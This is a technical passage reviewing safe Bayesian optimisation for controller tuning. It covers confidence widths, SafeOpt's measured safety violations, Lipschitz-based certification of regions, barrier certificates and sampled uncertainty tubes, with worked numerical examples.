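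With B = 1, R = s and δ = 5%, a fixed plan requires β = 3.4 for one input and 5.5 for 1,000 inputs. The adaptive determinant formula gives 5.0 when the data contain 5 units of information and 11.8 when they contain 55. The adaptive bound can therefore be narrower than a union bound over a grid in short experiments, but it becomes wider once the information exceeds the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is 6.9 for 1,000 inputs.

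A safe learner cannot fix its whole plan in advance, because it needs measured values to enlarge the safe set, but it could work in stages. Since σ(x) does not depend on the measured values, the learner could choose a batch of measurements inside the current safe set before taking any of them. If it then used only that batch's data to certify new inputs, the narrower widths would apply, with δ divided among the stages. The drawback is that each stage could not use the data from earlier ones. Hu and Simchi-Levi point out that the optimisation algorithms with the best known growth rates use batches or elimination in this way.

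Their lower bound is a worst case over kernels and sampling rules. It depends on the linear part of the kernel, whose slope the learner can distort. Whether a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone allows the same error is still open. The bound also doesn't rule out a narrower width for a particular rule, such as SafeOpt's choice of the widest interval. The constants in the proof are very small. For p = 1 and s = 1, its estimates apply only from about eight trillion measurements, although in the simplified example the effect is already large after 200.

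## Fixing the width at two standard deviations: measured violations

Hardly anyone runs SafeOpt with a width taken from these formulas. The quadrotor and Mars rover experiments used a constant of 2, and Fiedler and colleagues list later papers that use 3 (Helwa and colleagues, 2019; Baumann and colleagues, 2021) or 4 (Sukhija and colleagues, 2023). Under the random-function reading, widths of 2, 3 and 4 correspond to pointwise failure probabilities of 2.3%, 0.13% and 0.003%. None of these constants depends on the number of inputs, the number of rounds or the norm bound B.

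In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) know of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that used a proven bound. They suggest this is because the oldest formula has very large constants and the 2017 formula contains the information gain γ, which can be difficult to evaluate. The determinant formula has neither problem, but *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still describes β as a hyperparameter that the user sets to choose the confidence level.

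### How often a width of 2 fails to cover the function

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without SafeOpt. They generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with RKHS norm 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random inputs, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They gave the GP the correct kernel and noise variance, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed within two posterior standard deviations of the mean everywhere. The function left the bounds somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

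An average failure rate of 27% is not surprising for a width meant to hold only at a single point. A normal variable lies more than two standard deviations from its mean 4.6% of the time, and the interval is about seven lengthscales long, so the bound has several nearly independent chances to fail. With ten independent chances, the failure rate would be 37%.

The spread in failure rates is more informative than the average. With 10,000 repetitions, each function's failure rate has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so almost all of the spread comes from differences between functions. Because no function can fail more than 10,000 times, the reported mean and standard deviation imply that at least one function left its bounds in over 80% of its data sets, and that at least 17 of the 100 did so in more than half.

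The 27% is an average over functions for which a width of 2 works well and functions for which it usually fails. An engineer with one machine has only one function, and the posterior standard deviation does not indicate which kind of function this is, because it does not depend on the measured values.

According to the March 2024 preprint, the inputs in this experiment came from [0, 1], but Fiedler and colleagues checked the bounds on [−2, 2]. The version published that September gives [0, 1] for both, with the same counts. It probably corrects the description, since a new experiment would be unlikely to reproduce both counts.

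If the preprint's description is correct, many of the failures could come from extrapolating far beyond the data. At −2, the nearest possible measurement is 14 lengthscales away, so the GP has returned to its prior and its interval is the same whatever the data. A function outside this interval would fail in every data set, which would also produce a large spread. If the published description is correct, the failures occurred in a region with about 14 measurements per lengthscale.

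### How often SafeOpt ran an unsafe input

Fiedler and colleagues next ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2 and everything else set correctly or cautiously. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that the interval had safe and unsafe parts, and set the Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on one function, from random safe starting points, and it made at least one unsafe query in 2,862 of those runs.

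Fiedler and colleagues chose this function because it showed many violations. Their paper reports an average failure rate of 3.95% over 100 functions, and 28.62% for the worst. They defend the choice by arguing that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function the assumptions allow, and that 10,000 runs leave no doubt about this function's failure rate. This is a fair test of the theorem, but the 3.95% average better describes how SafeOpt behaves on a typical function of this kind.

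The 2,727 and the 2,862 are counts of different events, so their similarity is a coincidence. The coverage experiment records a joint failure whenever a bound is wrong at any grid point. Most of these errors do no harm. An upper bound that is too low never certifies an unsafe input. A lower bound that is too high is also harmless if the function is still well above the threshold there, or if the learner never goes near that input. SafeOpt has an additional safety margin in this experiment because it certifies new inputs with a larger Lipschitz constant than necessary. The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues lacks this margin because it doesn't use a Lipschitz constant.

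The averages over functions are the better comparison. Of the data sets, 27% had a wrong bound somewhere, while 3.95% of SafeOpt runs contained an unsafe query. Even these percentages cannot be converted exactly into one another, because the experiments differ. The coverage experiment used 100 inputs spread over the whole interval, whereas SafeOpt collects its data inside the safe set, classifies inputs at the edge of that set, and keeps any bound that was once too high.

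### Real-β-SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues then replaced the constant with a valid width, computing β in each round from the determinant formula. The resulting algorithm, Real-β-SafeOpt, is otherwise the original SafeOpt. The user has to supply δ, a noise bound R and a norm bound B. Computing the determinant becomes slow for large data sets, but safe tuning rarely involves more than a few dozen trials.

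They set δ to 1% and tested three values of B on functions whose true norm was 10.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 (too low) | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe query, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with an unsafe query, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that did not start | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

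With the correct norm, the algorithm made no unsafe queries, although δ = 1% would have allowed 100 failed runs per function. The drawback was that in 30% of the runs it did not get started, presumably because it could not certify any inputs as safe beyond those it started with.

This follows from the formula, in which the width is never smaller than B. For B = 10, the width is at least five times the usual 2, so reaching a given margin takes at least 25 times as much data. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the first measurement leaves a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1. At β = 10, the lower bound is then about one unit below the measured value. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe cite experiments in which valid bounds were only slightly wider than the common heuristics, which is possible only when B is small.

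Final performance is the function's height above the threshold at the input the algorithm considers best, as a percentage of that height at the true maximum. It falls much less than expected from the number of failed starts. In the paper's other comparisons, the starting input comes from the same safe stretch as the maximum, so a run that never moves can still score well. If these runs started the same way, the score understates how much exploration was lost.

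### When the norm bound is wrong

The column for B = 2.5 shows what happens when an engineer computes β correctly from a wrong assumption. Averaged over functions, 0.859% of runs were unsafe, so a test based only on the average would have passed this setting under the permitted 1%. On the worst function, however, 1,338 of 10,000 runs (13.38%) were unsafe.

Overestimating B does not solve the problem either. Doubling the norm bound to B = 20 more than doubled the number of runs that did not start, to over two thirds of all runs, and an engineer has no reliable way to tell whether 20 is cautious or still too low. Several formulas express the RKHS norm exactly, for instance as an energy that gives more weight to high frequencies, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that converts the kind of knowledge an engineer has about a machine into a value for B. Numerical methods based on some of these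 formulas need exact function values and approach the norm from below, whereas safety requires an upper bound.

They therefore proposed a variant, LoSBO, whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound rather than B. *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Tokmak et al., 2024) instead estimates the norm from data.

### The case for a fixed width

The best argument for β = 2 is that it has worked in experiments. The quadrotor experiment with two gains had no violation in 30 trials, and Fiedler and colleagues themselves point to successful robot experiments with widths of 2, 3 and 4. They conclude in their preprint that SafeOpt-type algorithms do not ensure hard safety constraints in practice but produce "cautious" behaviour. On that view, β controls how boldly the learner explores, and a few violations are acceptable in exchange for finding good settings sooner.

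A fixed width is reasonable for many experiments. If a crash only means that a robot has to be picked up and restarted, a method that never risks one wastes trials. In the table, β = 2 also gave better final performance than the valid width. Fiedler and colleagues nevertheless consider a comparison of performance meaningless, because the two versions solve different problems. Finding a good constant by trial and error also causes the violations that the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

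The hardware record is weaker evidence than it looks. At an average violation rate of 3.95% per run, 17 independent runs would all be free of violations about half the time. A laboratory that tried the method on a dozen machines would most likely see no violations, so the record is compatible with the rate in the simulations. The hardware experiments also used other precautions, such as a threshold set well short of the point where damage begins. That may be good engineering, but it means the safety comes partly from the threshold and not only from β = 2.

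If some violations are acceptable, the learner can also adjust β as it goes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes such a method by Zhang and colleagues (2024). The user chooses an acceptable share of unsafe trials. After each trial, the algorithm updates a running total and computes the next β from it:

new total = old total + η (e − a).

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, a is the target rate and η is a step size. With a target of 5%, one violation raises the total as much as 19 safe trials lower it. The learner therefore becomes more cautious after a violation and less cautious after a series of safe trials.

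Unlike a constant β, one adjusted from observed violations uses feedback from the real machine, and the adjustment does not require B. But it controls the share of unsafe trials over a run, not the probability that the run contains any. A target of 5% allows five violations in 100 trials. The method also needs violations to detect that β is too small, so it is unsuitable where the first one would destroy the machine.

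### Wrong hyperparameters

A width can be too small even when β and B are right for the kernel, because the kernel may be wrong. The engineer usually has to guess its hyperparameters, the lengthscale and prior standard deviation, or fit them to data. If the lengthscale is too long, the posterior standard deviation grows too slowly away from the measurements, and the GP certifies inputs as safe on too little evidence.

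In the example from the first section, with one measurement of 1, a threshold of zero and β = 2, the certified region extends 0.31 lengthscales. If the engineer's lengthscale is four times the true one, the region extends 1.24 true lengthscales. The probability of being unsafe at its edge is 2.3% under the engineer's model but 35% under the correct model. The engineer would need β = 6.1 to get back to the correct region with the wrong lengthscale.

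Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of the same fourfold error on Real-β-SafeOpt, using Matérn functions. They report unsafe queries in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both are far above the δ of 1%.

Part of the explanation is that the norm depends on the lengthscale. For the Matérn kernel in that experiment, in one dimension, the squared norm of a rapidly varying function grows with the cube of the lengthscale. Overestimating the lengthscale fourfold can multiply the norm by up to √64 = 8, so a function with norm 10 under the true kernel may have a norm of up to 80 under the engineer's. The bound B = 10 was correct for the true kernel but can be too small for the engineer's.

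The opposite mistake, a lengthscale five times too short, made Real-β-SafeOpt explore less well. Modelling Matérn functions with a squared-exponential kernel barely changed performance when the lengthscale was right. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel.

Fitting the lengthscale does not reliably solve the problem. The usual method picks the hyperparameters under which the observed data are most probable. With few measurements, as at the start of safe learning, short and long lengthscales often explain the data about equally well, so the best fit may be much too long (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022, *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*). An earlier remedy shortens the lengthscale gradually during the run. Capone and colleagues reject it for safety-critical use because it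 only ensures that an optimiser eventually finds the maximum, and a safe learner needs accurate uncertainty estimates from the beginning.

Their own method keeps a whole range of lengthscales in play. It uses the random-function reading and has three steps.

1. Put a prior on the lengthscales and update it with the data.
2. Choose a shortest and a longest lengthscale for each input dimension, so that the true ones lie in this range with high posterior probability.
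3. Compute the posterior standard deviation with the shortest lengthscales, and multiply it by a factor c that makes it at least as large as the standard deviation for any lengthscales in the range.

For c, they prove that the square root of the product of the ratios longest/shortest, one per dimension, is large enough. The complete bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ c (β + 2‖y‖/s) σ′(x) for all x at once.

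Here σ′ is the standard deviation computed with the shortest lengthscales, β is the largest width required by any lengthscales in the range, s is the noise standard deviation, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. The mean μ may be computed with any lengthscales in the range. If the range excludes the true lengthscales with probability 2.5% and the bound for known lengthscales fails with probability 2.5%, the probability that either happens is at most 5%, by the union bound.

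This bound can be very wide. With two gains and a fourfold range for each lengthscale, c is 4, so the bound is at least 4β standard deviations wide, and reaching a given margin takes at least 16 times as much data. The term with ‖y‖ allows for the difference between the means that different lengthscales produce. For 25 measurements of about 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it equals 100, which would make the bound useless. Capone and colleagues suggest a smaller value if the engineer computes the means and finds them close together. They also note that a smaller c can be enough, for example with the squared-exponential kernel.

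They report that the bound performed significantly better in their experiments than both an ordinary GP and a fully Bayesian one, which averages over hyperparameters. That is plausible, because averaging gives little weight to a short lengthscale that is unlikely but possible, whereas the range method has to cover it.

In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues learn the GP prior from data on earlier tasks before the experiment starts, so the learner does not have to fit it to its first few measurements. The engineer then has to judge whether the earlier tasks resemble the new one, which requires knowledge of the machines rather than of an RKHS norm.

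## Certifying a whole region from finitely many points

A machine released for general use must be safe at every setting in its permitted range, which is usually continuous. A computer can evaluate a GP at only finitely many inputs, and a union bound over infinitely many inputs would allow each one a failure probability of zero. The usual solution is to prove safety with some margin on a finite grid, then use a limit on the steepness of f to extend the guarantee to the points in between.

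### Every grid point in every round

If f is a random draw from the GP prior, a valid width for a finite grid is easy to compute. Lemma 5.1 of Srinivas and colleagues covers a grid D with |D| points. With probability at least 1 − δ, f lies within β posterior standard deviations of the mean at every grid point in every round, if the width in round t is

β = √(2 ln(|D| π²t² / (6δ))).

A standard normal variable exceeds β in absolute value with probability at most exp(−β²/2). The formula sets this bound equal to 6δ/(π²t²|D|), one grid point's share of δ in round t. These shares add up to δ over all points and rounds.

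For 1,000 points and δ = 5%, β is 4.56 in round 1 and 6.26 in round 100. The formula does not include the norm bound B or the information gain γ. Some of the width comes from the rough estimate of the normal tail. If only lower bounds matter, exact normal quantiles give 4.01 and 5.81. With the same share of δ per round, a learner that checks only its own query in round 100 needs 4.52 rather than 5.81, so covering the whole grid requires about 65% more data at a given margin.

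### From the grid to the points in between

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, extend this bound to a continuous region. They assume that f is a draw from the GP, that the noise is Gaussian, and that both f and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous. The proof has three steps.

1. Choose a grid such that every input x in the region is within a distance τ of some grid point. For a cube with edge length r in up to four dimensions d, (1 + r/τ)^d points are enough. (In higher dimensions, r has to be the cube's diagonal.)
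2. Apply the union bound to the M grid points, which gives β = √(2 ln(M/δ)) for a single round.
3. Move from x to the nearest grid point. Over this distance f changes by at most Lτ and the posterior mean by at most L′τ, where L′ is the mean's own Lipschitz constant. The posterior standard deviation changes by at most an amount ω(τ).

Together, these steps show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

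|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + (L + L′)τ + βω(τ) for all x in the region.

The kernel and the data determine L′ and ω(τ), so L is the only unknown constant.

This grid exists only in the proof. The learner evaluates the bound directly at whichever inputs it needs, so the grid can be extremely fine. In one simulation, Lederer and colleagues used τ = 10⁻⁸ on a region measuring 10 by 8, or about 10¹⁸ grid points. With δ = 1%, β is then 9.6, compared with 4.8 for a grid of 1,000 points. Using 10¹⁵ times as many grid points therefore only doubles β, which takes four times as much data to offset.

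The grid has to be this fine because ω(τ) shrinks only with the square root of τ. Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential with a prior standard deviation and lengthscale of 1, and the data are the simulation's 81 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Then βω(τ) can be as large as 0.095 even at τ = 10⁻⁸, which is almost as large as the noise standard deviation. Making it ten times smaller would require a grid 100 times finer.

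The theorem covers a single data set, so Lederer and colleagues divide δ among the rounds to cover them all, as in the lemma for finite grids. In the example, this raises β in round 100 from 9.6 to 10.6 and requires 21% more data. Because β grows only like √(log n), the error bound tends to zero as long as the posterior standard deviation falls slightly faster than 1/√(log n). Lederer and colleagues note that with the 2017 fixed-function width and a squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation would have to fall like 1/(log n)^((d+1)/2).

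### A Lipschitz constant from the kernel

Engineers can sometimes derive L from a simple physical model. If they cannot, the GP prior provides a value, because the slope of a GP draw is itself a GP. Lederer and colleagues bound the expected maximum of this slope process and add an allowance from the Borell–TIS inequality, which the section on trajectories used for maxima along a path. In one dimension, the result is

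L = √(2 ln(2/δ_L)) v + 12√6 · max(v, √(rq)).

Here v is the prior standard deviation of the slope, r is the length of the region, and q is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. The true function is steeper than L with probability at most δ_L. By the union bound, the complete guarantee fails with probability at most δ + δ_L. Lederer and colleagues set δ and δ_L to 1% each, so their guarantee holds with probability at least 98%.

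The formula gives very large values of L, such as 112 for the squared-exponential kernel above with δ_L = 1% and a region ten lengthscales long. Rice's formula shows that the steepest slope exceeds 3.6 with probability at most 1%, so this L is about 31 times larger than necessary. Almost all of L comes from the second term, so making δ_L a hundred times smaller raises L by only 1%. In their own simulation, Lederer and colleagues found their constant 10 to 100 times too large. They consider this unimportant because L is multiplied by the tiny τ, which is reasonable when the grid exists only in a proof but not when a computer has to visit every grid point.

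The theorem also requires a smoother kernel than the Matérn kernel used in the quadrotor experiments. If f is instead treated as a fixed function with norm at most B, the norm bound itself limits its slope. With that Matérn kernel, f changes by at most √3·Bκ per lengthscale, where κ is the prior standard deviation.

### What a smaller Lipschitz constant saves

A computer can certify a whole region by checking that every grid point satisfies

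μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h + Lτ.

Any input between grid points is then safe too, because f can fall by at most Lτ between the nearest grid point and that input. The table assumes a cube with edge length 1, a single round with δ = 5%, and an allowance Lτ of 0.1. With L = 10 the grid needs τ = 0.01, and with L = 5 it needs τ = 0.02.

| Dimensions | Grid points, L = 10 | Grid points, L = 5 | β, L = 10 | β, L = 5 |
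|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 51 | 3.90 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 10,201 | 2,601 | 4.95 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 104 million | 6.8 million | 6.55 | 6.12 |

Halving L allows a grid with twice the spacing and about 1/2^d as many points. The number of points affects β only through its logarithm, so the amount of data needed for a given margin falls by just 9% to 13%.

The learner can instead keep the fine grid and use the smaller allowance. Suppose f is 0.2 above the threshold at some grid point. With L = 10 and τ = 0.01, the allowance is Lτ = 0.1, and the measurements have to resolve the remaining 0.1. With L = 5 on the same grid, 0.15 remains, and the learner needs 56% less data.

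A finer grid has a similar effect without a better Lipschitz constant. With L = 10 and τ = 0.001, a margin of 0.19 remains, and the learner needs 62% less data than with τ = 0.01. However, the computer must check a million points instead of 10,201. In four dimensions it would have to check about 10¹², too many for most experiments. More computation can therefore replace measurements on the machine, and a smaller L reduces the computation needed.

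### Regions of attraction

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its resting point. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) uses a grid to certify part of this region while learning the system's dynamics. The method starts from a Lyapunov function V, which, like an energy, is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V decreases along the motion at every state with 0 < V ≤ c, every trajectory that starts in the region V ≤ c stays there and converges to the resting point.

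The rate of change of V depends linearly on the unknown part of the dynamics, so a GP model of that part gives a mean and standard deviation for the rate at every state. A grid state passes if the upper bound on the rate is below −Lτ. The algorithm finds the largest c for which all grid states in the region pass, takes a measurement at the most uncertain state inside, and repeats.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. The motor is too weak to recover the pendulum from more than 30°. The learner's initial model was linear, ignored friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. Treated as exact, this model gave a region that included unsafe states. The algorithm started with angles up to 5° and angular velocities up to 10° per second. After 100 measurements, it had certified a larger region that lay inside the true one.

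More data cannot close all of the remaining gap, because states where V decreases by less than Lτ fail the test even if the learner knows the dynamics exactly. Only a finer grid or a smaller L can add them to the certified region.

The safety theorem uses the oldest confidence width for a fixed function, with its factor of 300, and covers all states and rounds at once. For the simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues treated the unknown dynamics as a random function and set β to 2. By the union bound, a joint guarantee over the 250,000 states in their grid at δ = 5% would require β = 5.55, even for a single round, and 7.7 times as much data as β = 2 for the same margin.

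The theorem uses one global Lipschitz constant L, but the experiment's notebook, reproduced in notebook.community's *inverted pendulum*, computes a separate value at each grid state. According to its comments, the worst-case constant would be too conservative because, under the chosen kernel, the unknown dynamics become steeper further from the resting point. This steepness adds a term to L that grows with the square of the distance from that point.

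Berkenkamp and colleagues say these constants hold with high probability, but the values in the code are too small for that. The code limits the slope of the unknown dynamics at a given state to 2κ/ℓ, where κ is the prior standard deviation at that state and ℓ is the lengthscale. For the Matérn part of the kernel, the slope in any one direction has a prior standard deviation of at least √3·κ/ℓ, so the limit is at most 1.15 standard deviations. Under the code's own prior, the slope at a single state has at least about a 25% chance of exceeding the limit.

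The code also uses the signed value of the initial model's acceleration, although the formula requires an upper bound on its magnitude. This makes L too small wherever the acceleration is negative. Other parts of L are worst-case sums and may compensate for both errors. The certified region stayed inside the true one, but this result comes from a single simulated pendulum.

Fewer grid points are enough if the system only has to stay inside a region and does not have to return to rest. The error bounds then need to hold only on the region's boundary, because a continuous trajectory cannot leave without crossing it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) prove this in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* for a controller that takes a computed safe action at the boundary. On a grid of 500 by 500 states, the boundary of a convex region passes through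 at most about 2,000 cells. The union bound over those cells gives β = 4.60, instead of 5.55 for the whole grid, which reduces the data needed by 31%.

Fisac and colleagues also use this result when the model turns out to be wrong in part of the state space. The system can retreat to a smaller region where the model still agrees with the data along the boundary. In their experiment, a real quadrotor learned to fly up and down near the ground without crashing, and backed away when a fan created a disturbance it had not encountered before.

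### Barrier certificates and uneven grids

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, also certify that a system stays inside a region. Their barrier function b is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. At every state in the region, some available control must achieve

ḃ(x) + c·b(x) ≥ 0,

where ḃ is the rate of change of b and c is a positive constant. Deep inside the region, b may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

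A Lyapunov function has to decrease everywhere except at the resting point, so a barrier function permits more kinds of motion and often certifies a larger region. Wang and colleagues compare the two on a known system with two state variables. According to their printed formulas, the barrier function certifies a region with about 65% more area.

Their grid is dense only where the margin is small. Suppose the left-hand side of the condition has Lipschitz constant L and exceeds zero by a margin m at some state, even in the GP's worst case. Checking that state then certifies the condition at every state within a distance m/L of it.

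For example, take a line of length 1 with L = 2, where the margin rises steadily from 0.02 at one end to 1.02 at the other. An even grid must be fine enough for the smallest margin, so each point certifies 0.01 on either side and covering the line takes 50 points. With balls of different sizes, four points are enough. The first certifies a stretch of length 0.04, and each later one certifies a stretch three times as long as the one before.

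Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed and flew in a constant wind. The quadrotor flew up and down inside an ellipsoid to determine how fast it could safely move vertically. The certified speed at the centre of the ellipsoid rose by a factor of 3.2, and the quadrotor never left the certified region. The checked states clustered near the top and bottom of the ellipsoid and at downward speeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that they clustered at downward speeds because the rotors cannot produce reverse thrust.

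The paper gives no values for the Lipschitz constants, so a reader cannot recompute the size of the balls. Its probability claim is also too strong. Wang and colleagues assign a confidence of 95.5% to β = 2 and 99.7% to β = 3, and they claim in their lemma that this confidence holds for all states at once, but these probabilities apply to a single state and a single component of the dynamics. For a joint guarantee with δ = 5% over 1,000 checked states and one component, the union bound gives β = 4.45. Checking fewer states reduces β, so the uneven grid saves some data as well as computation.

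### Tubes from sampled functions

Tokmak and colleagues use neither a Lipschitz constant nor normal quantiles. They call the envelope of their randomly drawn functions an uncertainty tube. Because the tube is random, the guarantee has two probability levels. If the draws do not make the tube unusually narrow, the true functions leave it with probability at most 10%. The chance of an unusually narrow tube is at most 0.1%, so the failure probability in one round is at most 10.1%.

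In the first of their two theorems, the number of draws depends on the grid. A tube for F functions on N grid points consists of 2NF numbers, one upper and one lower bound per function and point. The theorem requires slightly more than 2NF/0.1 draws. For one function on 1,000 points, this is the 21,338 draws mentioned in the first section. The pendulum experiment has three functions on 10,201 points, so the theorem would require about 619,000 draws in each round, or 19 billion function values.

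Halving the spacing of a two-dimensional grid gives four times as many points. The theorem requires four times as many draws, each with four times as many values, so the computation grows sixteenfold. With the Gaussian union bound at δ = 5%, the same refinement raises β from 4.95 to 5.22 and requires 11% more data.

The first theorem requires far more draws than necessary. Under the model, the true function and the draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to extend beyond all the others. If 41 of 21,338 draws touch the envelope, the true function leaves it with a probability of roughly 41/21,339, or 0.2%, although 10% would be allowed. The second theorem uses this estimate to reduce the number of draws. The algorithm draws some functions, counts how many touch the envelope, and starts again with a larger sample if the count is too high for the tube to be reliable.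 In the example, it stopped at 674 draws, of which 28 touched the envelope, so the estimated probability that the true function leaves it is about 4%.

In the pendulum experiment, the arm had to stay within 90° and the pendulum within 45° of upright throughout each trial of 1,000 time steps. After 20 trials without a violation, the pendulum swung much less around upright with the best gains than with the initial ones.

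The 20 safe trials are weak evidence for the stated probabilities. They show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 14% per trial, and the guarantee already allows about 10% per round. The model's kernel lengthscale was also conservative. It equalled the distance between neighbouring grid points, so each measurement gave information about only a few grid steps in any direction.

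The tubes' guarantee has two limits. First, it assumes that the true function follows the same distribution as the fitted draws. Tokmak and colleagues fit each draw to the data by changing its random coefficients as little as possible, and the resulting distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior. Second, the tubes cover only the grid points. This is enough for tuning, where the learner runs only settings on the grid. But the model also allows functions with jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant, so for these functions the guarantee cannot be extended to the points in between.

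### Is a random function good enough?

The lemma for finite grids, the bounds of Lederer and colleagues and the sampled tubes all treat f as random. Fiedler and colleagues reject this approach for hard safety constraints, because the engineer has one particular machine and a guarantee averaged over many functions may have little bearing on it. In their simulations with β = 2, the worst function had about seven times as many unsafe runs as the average.

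Lederer and colleagues defend the random-function reading mainly because an engineer can compute everything it requires, but can't compute the norm bound B. They also argue that a fixed-function bound covers too few functions when the kernel is smooth. With a squared-exponential kernel, every function with a finite norm is analytic, so its values on a small interval determine it everywhere.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a rough function is a problem for both readings. Draws from that GP are analytic too, and functions with finite norm can also come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. As they approach a rough function, their norms grow without limit. In the random-function reading, the prior probability of functions close to the rough function becomes very small instead.

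Tokmak and colleagues consider worst-case guarantees desirable when safety is paramount, but they accept guarantees that treat the function as random because a tight B is hard to obtain. They point out that methods for estimating B or a Lipschitz constant from data are either heuristic or give guarantees that average over functions. An engineer who estimates B this way therefore no longer has a worst-case guarantee for a fixed function.

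If δ is small, a random-function guarantee also implies a guarantee for most individual functions. When the overall failure probability is at most δ, at most a share √δ of the functions drawn from the prior can fail with probability above √δ. For δ = 1%, up to 10% of functions could fail more than 10% of the time. For δ = 0.01%, at most 1% of functions could fail more than 1% of the time. On a grid of 1,000 points, lowering δ from 1% to 0.01% raises β in the first round from 4.90 to 5.76 and moderately increases the data required, by 38%.

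The calculation is only as good as the prior. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) fit the kernel under constraints that keep the slopes of its draws consistent with what the engineer knows about the function. A manufacturer with data from many machines of the same type can also check how often the bounds fail across them, and in that case an average over functions is meaningful. The builder of a single new machine has no such record and must choose the prior by judgement, as with B.

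## Expanding the safe set with one global Lipschitz constant

The previous section used a Lipschitz constant to fill the small gaps between grid points that had already passed a safety test. SafeOpt uses it to move outwards into untried territory. An input x′ joins the safe set when l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h for some safe input x with lower bound l(x). The learner can therefore step at most this far from x:

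largest step = (l(x) − h) / L.

The numerator is the certified margin at x. More measurements can raise it, but only up to the true margin f(x) − h. The denominator is the same across the whole domain, so the steepest point of f limits the step length everywhere, even if that point lies deep in the unsafe region.

### Speed and reach

An L that is too large slows exploration and can also put safe inputs permanently out of reach. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line with a grid spacing of τ = 0.1, f is never steeper than 1, and the learner has measured so often that its lower bounds equal f. To reach the best input, it has to cross a plateau of length 10, where f exceeds the threshold by a margin of 1, and then a dip where the margin falls to 0.3.

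| L | Largest step on the plateau | Expansions needed to cross it | Largest step at the bottom of the dip | Best setting reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.3 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 50 | none | no |

Steps are rounded down to the grid. With L = 2, the learner only expands more slowly. With L = 4, it also never gets past the dip, because expansion stops wherever the margin is below Lτ = 0.4. This example assumes f is known exactly, so more data would not help. If f is known only to within ε, expansion can stop wherever the margin is below Lτ + ε.

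As L increases, the number of measurements needed to certify the next grid point grows large well before expansion stops. With a margin of 0.1, a grid spacing of τ = 0.01, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2, repeated measurements have to resolve the remaining margin of 0.1 − Lτ. That takes about 5 measurements with L = 1, 16 with L = 5 and 400 with L = 9. With L = 10, the remaining margin is zero, so no number of measurements is enough.

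On a continuous domain, a learner that knows f exactly never stalls, because every positive margin allows a positive step, but the steps can become very short. If f falls towards the threshold with slope 1, each step with L = 2 halves the margin, and five steps reduce it from 1 to 0.03. With L = 10, the same reduction takes 33 steps.

SafeOpt's theorem doesn't show either effect. Its bound on the number of rounds already allows for expansions that add only one input each, so a larger L does not raise the bound. The theorem also compares the result only with the best input reachable under the given L. When L is too large, the set of reachable inputs shrinks, and the run ends normally with no sign that safe inputs remain beyond the dip.

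### When L is too small

An L that is too small invalidates the safety proof. Suppose f falls with slope 2, but the engineer has set L = 1. SafeOpt certifies every setting within a distance of 1 from a setting with a certified margin of 1, but f reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.5. The settings between 0.5 and 1 away in the direction of the fall are therefore certified but unsafe, even though the lower bound at the starting setting was correct.

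More data make this error more dangerous. Early in a run, the lower bound is well below f, which shortens the steps and can compensate for the wrong L. If the certified margin in the example were only 0.5, the step would be 0.5 and every new setting would be safe. As measurements accumulate, the lower bound rises toward f and the steps lengthen, so a run can go well for many rounds before it fails.

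SafeOpt's rule does not use the GP's prediction at the new input, so it can certify an input as safe even when the GP's upper bound there is below the threshold. If this happens, L or one of the GP bounds must be wrong, and checking for it takes very little computation.

### LoSBO: safety without the GP

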